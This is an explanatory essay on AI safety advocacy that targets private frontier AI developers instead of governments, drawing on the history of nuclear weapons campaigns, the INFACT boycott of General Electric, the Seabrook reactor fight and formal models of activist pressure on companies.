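# Private companies, not governments, as the targets of AI safety advocacy

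## Who builds nuclear weapons and who builds frontier AI

AI safety advocates are campaigners, researchers and charities who want to reduce the harm that advanced AI could do, from misuse by criminals to a loss of human control over the systems. Many lobby governments for laws and treaties. Others directly target frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They protest outside offices, write to directors, buy shares, or urge customers and employees to leave.

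The movement against nuclear weapons is the obvious precedent for AI safety advocacy, since it also confronted a technology whose inventors warned of catastrophe. It directed little of its effort at companies because governments ordered the bombs, paid for them and owned them. Campaigners who wanted fewer bombs therefore had to persuade governments. Frontier AI is built by private firms, which decide which models to train and fund the work with money from investors and customers. A firm's board can stop its own project immediately, without a parliament's approval, but rival firms can continue theirs.

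### Nuclear weapons and the campaigns against them

The United States government commissioned the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and spent about $2 billion on them, though most of Congress did not know what the money was for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the federal government exclusive control of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode, and of the plants that produced it. A civilian agency ran the design and production of weapons for the armed forces. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also kept the work under state control. Private companies could not lawfully build bombs independently and would have had no buyers for them.

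Governments could also cancel what they had ordered. In April 1960, Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that the aircraft maker de Havilland was building. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and President Reagan revived it four years later. Rockwell, the manufacturer, lobbied hard for the aircraft, but only the government could decide whether to build it.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which began in London in February 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its supporters marched at Easter between London and Aldermaston, where the government had its weapons laboratory. The campaign's best hope was the Labour Party, which might form the next government. The party's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in October 1960 but reversed the decision a year later.

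The US nuclear freeze campaign grew out of a 1980 proposal by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Organisers took it to town meetings and state ballots, and then to Congress, which controlled the defence budget. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to release money for the new MX missile.

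The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition formed in 2007, lobbied diplomats and sought out governments willing to ban the weapons even if the nuclear powers did not take part. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### The companies that build frontier AI

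OpenAI and Anthropic built ChatGPT and Claude on their own initiative, not on government orders, and the other leading developers are also companies or parts of companies. In 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, soon after xAI had merged with the social network X (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, so anyone who wants to press xAI as a shareholder now has to invest in SpaceX.

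Anthropic followed in November with the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) put the final count at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. That comes to about $93.5 billion.

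OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a public offering in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but by 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

The table below is current as of late 2026 and gives the date of any older figure. Several entries depend on dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share than others.

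| Developer | Home country | Who holds voting control | Main sources of revenue | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director | Business customers, then consumer subscriptions | No |
| Anthropic | United States | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters; a trust elects most of the board | Business customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
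| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company); head office in London | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | Alphabet's advertising, cloud computing and subscriptions | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta | United States | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Advertising | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Elon Musk, who had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its public offering | Leased computing capacity, Grok and X | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
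| Alibaba (Qwen models) | China | No majority holder; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Online retail and cloud computing | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (2025) | Fees for model access, with backing from Liang's hedge fund | No (early 2026) |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | China | Founders and private investors, Alibaba among them (2025) | Subscriptions and fees for model access | No (early 2026) |
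| Mistral | France | Founders and private investors; the chip-equipment maker ASML took about 11% in 2025 | Business and government contracts | No |

Large shareholders in frontier AI companies often have little control over them. OpenAI's commercial arm is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation has special rights, held by no other shareholder, to replace those directors at any time. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity. Microsoft held roughly 27% but could not appoint a director. Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic, where they hold non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

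The source of a company's revenue also matters to a campaigner choosing a target. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). At Anthropic the share is about 80%, EMARKETER estimates in *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER also expected only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in a given week of 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT. A boycott by ordinary users would therefore cost Anthropic fairly little, while a few large corporate clients could hurt it. Meta and Google earn most of their revenue from advertising, so neither needs its AI models to cover their own costs for now.

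xAI's figures are the oddest. SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of the whole company's revenue, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported. That sum includes rent for computers that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's direct competitors. Axios put the Anthropic contract at $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the quarter, it alone supplied about half of the AI revenue. Rivals in this industry are sometimes each other's suppliers, and a campaign that hurts one may take income from another.

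### Private and public politics

*Private politics*, a term the political economist David Baron introduced in the early 2000s, covers attempts to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly rather than through law or government. *Public politics* covers attempts to change conduct through legislatures, regulators, courts or elections. Both may target the same company. A lawsuit against OpenAI is public politics because a judge would compel the company to act, while a letter asking OpenAI's directors to delay a model is private politics.

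Private politics works because companies need other people's cooperation. An AI developer needs investors above all, because training runs and data centres cost more than sales bring in. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion in the autumn of 2026 but lowered the target to no more than $20 billion when investors showed less interest than it expected. Investors usually hold back over price and seldom over safety, but the company has to adjust either way. Directors can dismiss a chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. Customers can switch to a competitor, which is easy when several firms sell similar models. Skilled researchers are scarce, and they can resign or speak out. Insurers can raise the price of liability cover or decline to offer it.

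Governments also belong on the list, because they buy AI services and issue permits. That makes some cases hard to classify. When an official writes safety conditions into a software purchase, the government is acting as a customer, but it also has the power to legislate.

Until recently most AI safety advocates used neither method in public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which people worried about AI took jobs at the leading developers, in government or at think tanks, and argued for caution from there. Several organisations now work in the open:

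- PauseAI, an international network of volunteers that began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful models and forbids its members to break the law.
- Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a one-sentence statement in May 2023 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
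- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that dates from 2014, published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

The Future of Life Institute's letter put its request to the laboratories first and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other campaigns have left governments out. Transformer reported that activists who went on hunger strike over superintelligence in 2025 directed their demands at the developers, whereas climate activists had used the same tactic to pressure governments.

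### Contractors and governments

Private companies also did much of the physical work on nuclear weapons, which makes the contrast with frontier AI less sharp. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Boeing built the Minuteman missile and Lockheed built the Polaris. In the 1980s some campaigners organised a boycott of General Electric over its weapons work. More recently, the Dutch peace group PAX has published lists of the banks and pension funds that finance nuclear weapons producers, to shame them into divesting.

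The government could replace these firms, though. DuPont had never wanted to stay in the plutonium business, and when it left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over and the reactors kept running. The government owned the site and the product, and it had the money to hire someone else. A campaign that persuaded one contractor to withdraw would have caused the government delay and trouble without reducing its stockpile.

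Governments are deeply involved in AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments also control what developers may buy and release. The US government licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and Chinese developers must register a chatbot with the country's internet regulator before offering it to the public. OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

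Some governments also invest in AI developers. Kitson reported that the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX was among the existing investors in talks to join OpenAI's latest funding round. France's public investment bank holds a stake in Mistral, and funds belonging to several Chinese cities have invested in the Beijing developer Zhipu. A private company that campaigners target may therefore have a state among its shareholders.

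Governments can also punish a developer. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 and designated it a supply-chain risk, and a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

Even so, a state has much less control over a frontier model than over a warhead. A contract worth up to $200 million is small beside the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its public offering. A government can restrict or forbid a model by law, but it cannot end the project by cancelling an order, because it did not commission the model. If a defence ministry cancels its contract with an AI developer, it gives up its own use of the model, but the developer keeps selling to its other customers.

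## How outside pressure changes a company's decision

Companies usually engage in conduct that campaigners dislike because it earns money or keeps them level with rivals. Campaigners without a board seat have to change those incentives from outside. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) traced their influence to the possibility that the public will support them. An activist group is small and poor compared with its target, but the company cannot be sure how many customers will join the campaign.

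Greenpeace used that uncertainty against Coca-Cola when it objected to the hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, in the company's refrigerators. The dispute threatened Coca-Cola with bad publicity worldwide but, as Baron (2003) pointed out, had nothing to do with the price of Coke or the activities of Pepsi. The company promised to eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the 2004 Olympics.

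### The decision to concede

Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, built a formal model of such encounters. In their account a campaign consists of a demand, a promised reward if the company meets the demand, and a threat of harm if it refuses. Leaving the reward aside for a moment, the company's decision comes down to a comparison:

c ≤ p × h

- c is the profit the company would give up by complying.
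- h is the profit it would lose if the activists carried out their threat in full.
- p is the company's estimate of the probability, between 0 and 1, that the harm will follow a refusal.

The product p × h is the expected harm. The company concedes if complying costs no more than that.

This simplifies the original, in which the company concedes if π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h. Here x_0 is the company's present practice, x_D is the practice the activists demand, π is the profit from each, and r is the reward. Rearranging gives π(x_0) − π(x_D) ≤ h + r, where the left-hand side is the c of the shorter formula. Baron and Diermeier's basic version assumes that the activists will do what they threaten, so it needs no discount for the chance that they won't. They use p instead for the chance that the target responds to pressure at all, rather than refusing whatever the cost.

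Credibility matters because carrying out a threat takes effort. Once a company has refused, a long boycott means years of work, and the activists may be tempted to drop it and move on. A company that expects this will put the probability of them carrying out the threat close to zero. A group that has seen earlier campaigns through is more believable, so activists who plan to run many campaigns have a reason to finish the present one.

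A larger demand costs a company more to meet, which gives it more reason to resist. Publishing the results of a safety test costs a frontier developer very little. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence would cost some developers most of their value to investors, and hardly any boycott could cost them that much. Smaller demands are easier to win, though they may be worth less to advocates.

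Rewards such as public praise, expert help or new customers help offset what a company loses by complying. Baron (2012) distinguished confrontational activists, who threaten a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who help a company find benefits in changing its practices. Threats dominate in Baron and Diermeier's model partly because activists have to deliver a reward only if the company gives in and carry out the harm only if it refuses. If the company will probably give in, they probably won't have to carry out the threat. In their worked example, if rewards and harms are equally hard to deliver, a target with an 80% chance of being responsive faces a threat four times the size of the promised reward. Rewards can also backfire by making the disputed business more profitable and drawing more investment into it.

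By the same reasoning, activists will prefer companies that are likely to respond and easy to campaign against, and they will ask more of those whose practices are already fairly good. A developer with a reputation for listening to safety concerns may therefore attract more pressure than one with a reputation for ignoring them. Because companies can foresee this, even a fairly flexible one has an incentive to look stubborn.

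Companies can also fight back. When they do, Baron and Diermeier give the campaign's chance of success as θh / (θh + f), where θ is public support, h is how hard the activists attack, and f is how hard the company fights. If public support is 1 and the company fights as hard as the activists attack, the chance is one half. Doubling public support raises it to two thirds. If support stays at 1 and the company fights three times as hard as the activists attack, the chance falls to one quarter.

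Activists who win one concession can then ask for another, and a company that expects this has less reason to concede. Activists can avoid this problem by promising to stop and building a record of keeping such promises. AI safety advocates would find that hard because they belong to many separate groups. If PauseAI agreed to leave a developer alone, Stop AI could still blockade its offices.

When activists could target any of several companies, pressure on one can lead all of them to change. Each has a reason to improve a little more than the others so that the activists go elsewhere. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which companies bid to avoid a campaign. They add that it gives an industry a reason to act collectively, since companies that agree on a common standard no longer have to outbid each other.

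### A delay at Anthropic

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that campaigners demand that Anthropic delay a new model for more safety tests, and that the delay would cost a tenth of one quarter's revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so the delay would cost $1.7 billion. At that quarter's rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a year-long boycott would have to remove 2.5% of sales to cost as much.

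That figure assumes that Anthropic is certain the boycott will happen. The threatened loss would have to be 5% of sales if its directors put the chance at one half, and 25% if they put it at one in ten. If some large customers promised to reward the delay with contracts worth an extra $500 million, the expected loss from the boycott would need to reach only $1.2 billion, or about 1.8% of sales.

The calculation treats revenue as if it were profit, but a company that sells less of its model also needs less computing power. It is hard to say how much Anthropic would save. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of that due in the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It would owe that money even if customers left. It had also bought computing power at high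 prices under short-term deals, which it could let lapse. If it saved nothing, a 2.5% loss of sales would cut its adjusted operating profit, which Nolan put at 15% of revenue, by about a sixth.

A boycott that cut Anthropic's sales by 2.5% would look small next to the company's growth. Revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that rate sales grow by 2.5% in about six days. The directors might struggle to see the boycott's effect in the accounts. It would take $425 million off a quarter like the third, less than the roughly $600 million that price cuts and discounts took off revenue between those two quarters. Growth also makes a delay more expensive, because each month's sales are larger than the last.

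Shareholders may care more about the company's future value than about a year's sales. Anthropic's offering price valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A 1% fall in that value is $14 billion, about eight times the assumed cost of the delay. Bad news about either the boycott or the delay could easily reduce the company's value by more than the revenue directly lost.

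The fear of falling behind is probably the largest omission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the original prospectus, identifies the company's core business plan as AI that improves itself. On that reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Directors who believe this will expect a delay to cost more than a tenth of a quarter's revenue. If they saw even a 1% chance that a delay would permanently halve the company's value, the expected loss would be $7 billion, and a year-long boycott would have to remove about 10% of sales to match it.

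Directors' values can make a company more receptive to safety campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Its board may therefore count a gain in safety as a benefit in its own right. A director who already partly agrees with the campaigners needs much less persuading than the revenue figures suggest.

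### Protests against states, companies and universities

Most activists cannot withhold billions of dollars, so they look for cheaper ways to harm a target, and these depend on the target. In *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008) compared protests in the United States that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1990. Some targets faced more transgressive protest than others, meaning protest that breaks rules or disrupts normal business. They attributed this to how vulnerable each target was and what it could do in response.

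Walker and colleagues considered three ways a target can respond to protest. It can repress a protest, as a government does when it sends in the police. It can facilitate one by opening an approved way to complain. Or it can make protest routine, so that a march becomes an ordinary event with a permit and an agreed route. Governments are well equipped for all three because they control the police and the courts and offer elections, hearings and representatives to write to. A company or a university has fewer of these means and depends more directly on the goodwill of its customers or students. Walker and colleagues found strong evidence that the choice of target shapes the form of protest.

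King (2011) noted that a few senior managers make a company's decisions and that people who own no shares have few conventional ways to reach them. Disruption should therefore matter more against a company than against a state. In the model, a sit-in or picket lets people with little money raise h.

The evidence is limited because newspapers are more likely to report large or disruptive protests, and the New York Times covers New York more closely than other cities. The comparison between targets holds only if the newspaper chose which protests to report in a similar way for each. Among more than 7,000 protests against American governments and businesses between 1960 and 1995, the tactics used against businesses became more routine late in the century. Companies may have encouraged this with the same mix of access and punishment that governments use. A frontier developer today has lawyers,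 security staff and a public relations department, and may be better prepared for protest than a company was in 1970.

### The boycott of General Electric

The boycott of General Electric (GE) over nuclear weapons is a test of the model. GE was an important weapons contractor in the 1980s and made the neutron trigger, which helps start the reaction, for every American nuclear bomb. It also sold light bulbs, refrigerators and hospital scanners, so ordinary people and hospitals could refuse to buy from it.

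INFACT, a campaign group in Boston, organised the boycott. It had previously boycotted Nestlé for six years over the marketing of baby formula in poor countries, so it could reasonably claim to see its campaigns through. Kathryn Mulvey of INFACT told Multinational Monitor (2001) that a campaign of this kind aims to change a company's "cost-benefit ratio", which is close to how Baron and Diermeier describe such campaigns. She also told the magazine that the group began work on nuclear weapons makers in 1984, gave GE notice in 1985 and launched the boycott on 12 June 1986.

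The boycott aimed to make GE stop producing nuclear weapons and cut back its promotion of them. Labour unions, religious groups, health associations and some GE shareholders backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989) reported that more than 270,000 people had signed pledges by early 1989. INFACT estimated that 3 million people were taking part. The pledge count is more reliable, since nobody could count the shoppers who had simply bought another brand of light bulb.

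Hospitals were a better source of pressure than shoppers. A single scanner can cost more than a million dollars, and Catholic and Protestant organisations that opposed nuclear weapons ran many American hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *GE boycott ends, victory declared* reported that INFACT named or described 33 medical institutions whose purchases it had influenced, and claimed that GE had lost $50.5 million in medical sales to competitors. MRI scanners accounted for $17.7 million of the claimed loss and CT scanners for $10.9 million.

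The campaign also targeted GE's image. *Deadly Deception*, a short documentary produced by INFACT about GE's weapons work and the pollution from its plants, won an Academy Award in 1992. At the ceremony, the director, Debra Chasnoff, called for a boycott of GE before an audience of millions. Peace Magazine's *General Electric on parole* credited the film with a large effect and suggested that the final push may have come from the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination that endorsed the boycott and added its hospitals to it.

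In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta, another defence contractor, for about $3 billion. The sale closed in April 1993. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott.

### Why General Electric sold

GE attributed the sale to poor business trends in the defence industry. The campaigners have never accepted this as the full explanation. Kelle Louaillier, a later director of the group, noted in ICAN's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production* that GE called its exit a "business decision". Louaillier took this as a sign that the campaign had worked, because it had set out to change the business case. Louaillier also said that GE spent four times as much on advertising its brand in 1989 as in the previous four years combined. If so, GE may have been worried about its reputation, though companies also advertise for other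 reasons.

The lost sales alone were too small to explain the decision. Spread over almost seven years, $50.5 million is about $7 million a year, while GE's medical business took in about $3.5 billion a year. The boycott cost that business roughly 0.2% of its revenue, and GE as a whole far less. INFACT's figure may be too high, since hospitals could have had other reasons to buy from a competitor. In *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business*, the group, now called Corporate Accountability, puts the lost medical sales at more than $100 million, which would still be only about 0.4% of the medical division's revenue.

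Meanwhile, the Cold War had ended and defence spending was shrinking. Military work made up about 13% of GE's revenue, according to Peace Magazine, but its future looked poor. An analyst quoted in the news report *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* predicted that defence spending would fall 5% in real terms within five years, and said that many companies were either leaving the business or buying a bigger share of it. Ford had sold its aerospace division in 1990, and IBM sold its defence business soon after GE did. Neither had faced a boycott like INFACT's, which suggests that GE might have sold even without the boycott.

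Under this model, both accounts could be partly true. If GE expected its weapons work to earn a small profit, a modest boycott might have changed its decision. If it expected to be better off without the division, c was already negative and the boycott did not change the outcome, though it may have affected the timing. Nobody outside GE's boardroom can say which was the case. The group's more recent wording is more cautious than its claim of victory. *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability* (Hartung 2024), written jointly with the group's staff, says that the boycott "helped secure" the end of GE's production of nuclear weapons parts.

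GE's withdrawal was also incomplete. The company kept its military jet engine business, which had supplied engines for the B-1 and B-2 bombers. Martin Marietta paid part of the price for GE's aerospace division in stock, which GE held until 1997.

### What happened to the weapons work

The United States did build fewer nuclear weapons, but because of government decisions. Louaillier said that the country was making five nuclear bombs a day when the campaign began and none when the campaign ended, and the American stockpile roughly halved between 1986 and 1993. Rocky Flats, a government plant in Colorado, stopped producing plutonium cores in 1989 after federal agents raided it over environmental crimes. In the early 1990s President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of warheads from service and cancelled further production. These decisions would have had much the same effect if GE had still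 been a nuclear weapons contractor.

GE had made the neutron triggers at a government plant in Florida, which Martin Marietta took over in 1992. The government later closed the plant and moved the work to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where a Honeywell subsidiary has been the contractor since 2017. The boycott may have pushed GE out of the nuclear weapons business, but the parts are still being made. AI safety advocates face a similar problem when one developer agrees to hold back and its rivals do not.

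Honeywell itself became a target in 1968, when activists in Minneapolis, its home city, founded the Honeywell Project to stop it making cluster bombs for the Vietnam War. They revived the campaign in the 1980s, this time also opposing its production of nuclear missile parts, and police arrested hundreds of people in blockades of the headquarters. In 1990 Honeywell moved its weapons business into a separate company, Alliant Techsystems, which kept making weapons and became the protesters' new target. In 1999 Honeywell merged with AlliedSignal, which ran a government plant in Kansas City that makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. By April 2026 Honeywell had outstanding nuclear weapons contracts with a potential value of at least $75 billion, the largest total for any company in PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*.

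That report is the latest in *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series that PAX publishes with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) listing nuclear weapons financiers. For a while, the number of institutions with significant exposure fell, as the campaigners wanted. Muñoz reported in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that it had dropped by a quarter since 2021, the year the UN ban treaty came into force.

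The trend has now reversed. PAX and ICAN found that 301 financial institutions had significant links to 25 nuclear weapons producers between January 2023 and September 2025. Investors held more than $709 billion in the producers' shares and bonds, over $195 billion more than in the previous analysis, though higher share prices may explain part of the increase. Banks also provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting. Governments and arms makers have been urging investors to finance defence as international tensions rise, and some institutions announced over the past year that they would change their policies on nuclear weapons.

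Most of these contractors could give up nuclear weapons at little financial cost. ICAN's *Nuclear weapons are bad business* (2022) put nuclear work at less than 0.5% of annual revenue for BAE Systems and about 2.5% for Boeing. But divestment threatens them with even smaller losses, because other investors will buy the shares that a pension fund sells. A frontier developer that stopped building more capable models would put far more of its business at risk, so campaigners seeking that would need a much stronger threat than the one the weapons makers have so far ignored.

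## Campaigns against the utilities that built nuclear power plants

The boycott of General Electric cut the company's revenue by a fraction of a percent. American opponents of nuclear power, who campaigned over much the same period, could threaten companies with far bigger losses. An electric utility building a reactor had much of its capital tied up in one unfinished plant, which couldn't earn anything until several public bodies had approved it. If opponents persuaded one of those bodies to refuse or delay approval, the utility could lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

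### How a utility paid for a reactor

Most large American utilities of the 1970s were private companies with a monopoly on electricity in their area. In exchange for the monopoly, a state commission set their prices. The New Hampshire Supreme Court (1988) described the usual method in terms of expenses, a rate base and a rate of return, which combine as follows:

R = E + (r × B)

- R is the revenue the utility may collect from customers in a year.
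- E is its expenses, such as fuel and wages.
- B is the rate base, the value of the plant and equipment on which it may earn a return.
- r is the rate of return the commission allows.

A utility could usually add a reactor to its rate base, and so charge customers more, only once the reactor was working, because most states allowed a return only on equipment that was "used and useful". The utility therefore had to pay for years of construction first, and it raised most of the money from investors. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a study for the US Congress, found that utilities needed more than $28 billion for new plants in 1982 and that over two-thirds of it came from outside the companies.

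Some states made an exception for construction work in progress (CWIP) and let a utility add part of an unfinished plant to its rate base, so that customers covered the financing costs as they arose. In other states, the utility recorded as income the return it could not yet collect and added that amount to the cost of the plant, to collect from customers after the plant opened. This "allowance for funds used during construction" raised reported profits but brought in no cash. By the early 1980s, it made up almost half of the utilities' reported return to shareholders.

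### Where opponents could intervene

Opponents had five main ways to obstruct a plant:

- A reactor needed a construction permit and later an operating licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Opponents could present evidence at the hearings, question the utility's witnesses and appeal to the courts.
- State rate commissions could refuse to let a utility charge for unfinished work, or exclude costs that they considered imprudent.
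- In some states, campaigners could put a proposed law to the voters.
- After the accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, federal regulators required a tested plan for evacuating the surrounding area. That normally needed the help of local officials.
- Protesters could occupy the site without anyone's approval, though police could remove them within days.

Federal law overrode state rules on nuclear safety, but states could still decide whether a plant made economic sense. Opponents who worried mainly about radiation therefore had good reason to talk about electricity bills.

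Voters also responded differently to safety and cost measures. California's Proposition 15, in June 1976, would have restricted existing reactors and blocked new ones unless the industry accepted full liability for accidents and two-thirds of the legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. The campaign against it, funded mostly by utilities, reactor makers and construction firms, spent about $4 million, roughly three times what supporters spent. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one. Six other states turned down similar proposals that November, again after heavy industry spending. On the same day, Missouri's voters banned utilities from charging for unfinished plants. By 1984 eight states had such bans, enacted by legislatures or voters.

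The campaign for Proposition 15 did lead California to pass milder laws days before the vote. One of them barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983 because its purpose was economic.

### How delay became financial risk

Suppose a utility has spent $1 billion on a half-built reactor, pays 10% annual interest on that money, and a court halts the work for three years. Interest for the first year is $100 million. If the utility cannot charge customers for unfinished work, it has to borrow that sum too, so the interest rises to $110 million in the second year and $121 million in the third. When work resumes, the utility has $1.331 billion in the plant, although no more of it has been built. If the state had let the utility charge customers for construction work in progress (CWIP), they would have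 paid $100 million each year and the balance would have stayed at $1 billion.

Lenders ask for a higher interest rate when a utility's debt is growing and its plant's opening date is slipping. At 15%, the same three years would add $521 million. Raising money by selling shares is also difficult, because investors mark down the share price. In 1981 the average utility's shares sold at 70% of the book value of its assets, so each new issue diluted what existing shareholders owned. A more expensive plant also raises customers' bills more when it opens. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that increase at 20% to 30% in the first year for a large plant owned by a small utility. The increase gave opponents another argument to take to the rate commission.

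Inflation makes these sums look worse than they were. If prices rose 7% a year in the example, the extra $331 million would be a real increase of only about 9%. The Office of Technology Assessment worked through a similar case with 7% inflation, 12% interest and construction costs rising slightly faster than other prices. Building the plant in 12 years instead of 8 made it 49% more expensive before adjusting for inflation, but only about 14% more expensive after. A utility still had to raise the full unadjusted amount, however, and a small one could run out of cash while building a plant that might eventually have paid for itself.

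### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire was a fairly small utility when it chose the coastal town of Seabrook for two large reactors in 1972. *Seabrook* (Bupp, 1985) traces how the project's estimated cost then grew. The last row of the table covers the one reactor that the owners finished and comes from WVCB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate* (2015).

| Date | Cost | Circumstances |
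|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About $900 million | Original plan for two reactors |
| 1976 | $2 billion | Dispute over the cooling system |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion | Company tries to sell part of its share |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion | Design changes after Three Mile Island |
| December 1982 | $5.25 billion | Added interest charges |
| March 1984 | $10.1 billion | Contractor's estimate, which the company rejected |
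| August 1990 | $6.2 billion | First reactor enters commercial service; second abandoned |

The first long delay came from a legal challenge by the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which argued that warm water from the plant's cooling tunnels would harm marine life. A regional official at the environmental agency approved the tunnels in 1975 and reversed the decision in 1976. The head of the agency restored the approval, a federal court overturned it on procedural grounds, and the agency approved the tunnels again in August 1978. Builders stopped and restarted work as the rulings changed.

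The Clamshell Alliance, a network of local anti-nuclear groups, used civil disobedience. On 1 May 1977 about 2,000 of its supporters occupied the Seabrook site, and police arrested more than 1,400. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The occupation made Seabrook famous but did not stop construction, which regulators had already suspended over the cooling tunnels. The group also opposed rate increases and tried to win over the utilities' shareholders, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*.

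Money became the main political issue after the state commission let the company charge customers for the unfinished plant. Hugh Gallen ran for governor in 1978 with the slogan "Whip CWIP" and beat the incumbent, who had vetoed a ban on the charges. Gallen signed a new ban that took effect on 7 May 1979, so the company had to carry the whole cost until the plant opened. In March 1980 it laid off 2,500 construction workers because of high interest rates, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest*. It reported a $60 million profit that year, but its income included $72 million in non-cash allowances for construction funds. It still paid $48 million in dividends.

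Bupp blamed both regulators and managers, but thought the costliest mistake was continuing after 1980, when the company could still have survived abandoning the plant. The court's figures support that criticism. The company had invested $214 million in the first reactor by the end of April 1979, just before the ban, and $1.77 billion by the end of 1987. It spent almost nine-tenths of the money after the ban, knowing that it could not charge customers until the reactor worked.

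Builders finished the Seabrook reactor in 1986, but Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, refused to help plan an evacuation. In October 1987 the company missed a $37.5 million interest payment. Time's *We Are in a Heap of Trouble* described this as something utilities virtually never did. The company asked for an emergency rate increase of 15%. In January 1988 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the ban on charging for unfinished work was constitutional and that the company was in effect asking customers for "a bailout". The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January, citing its investment in Seabrook, the delay in licensing and the ban, as the same court later recorded in *Appeal of Richards* (1991).

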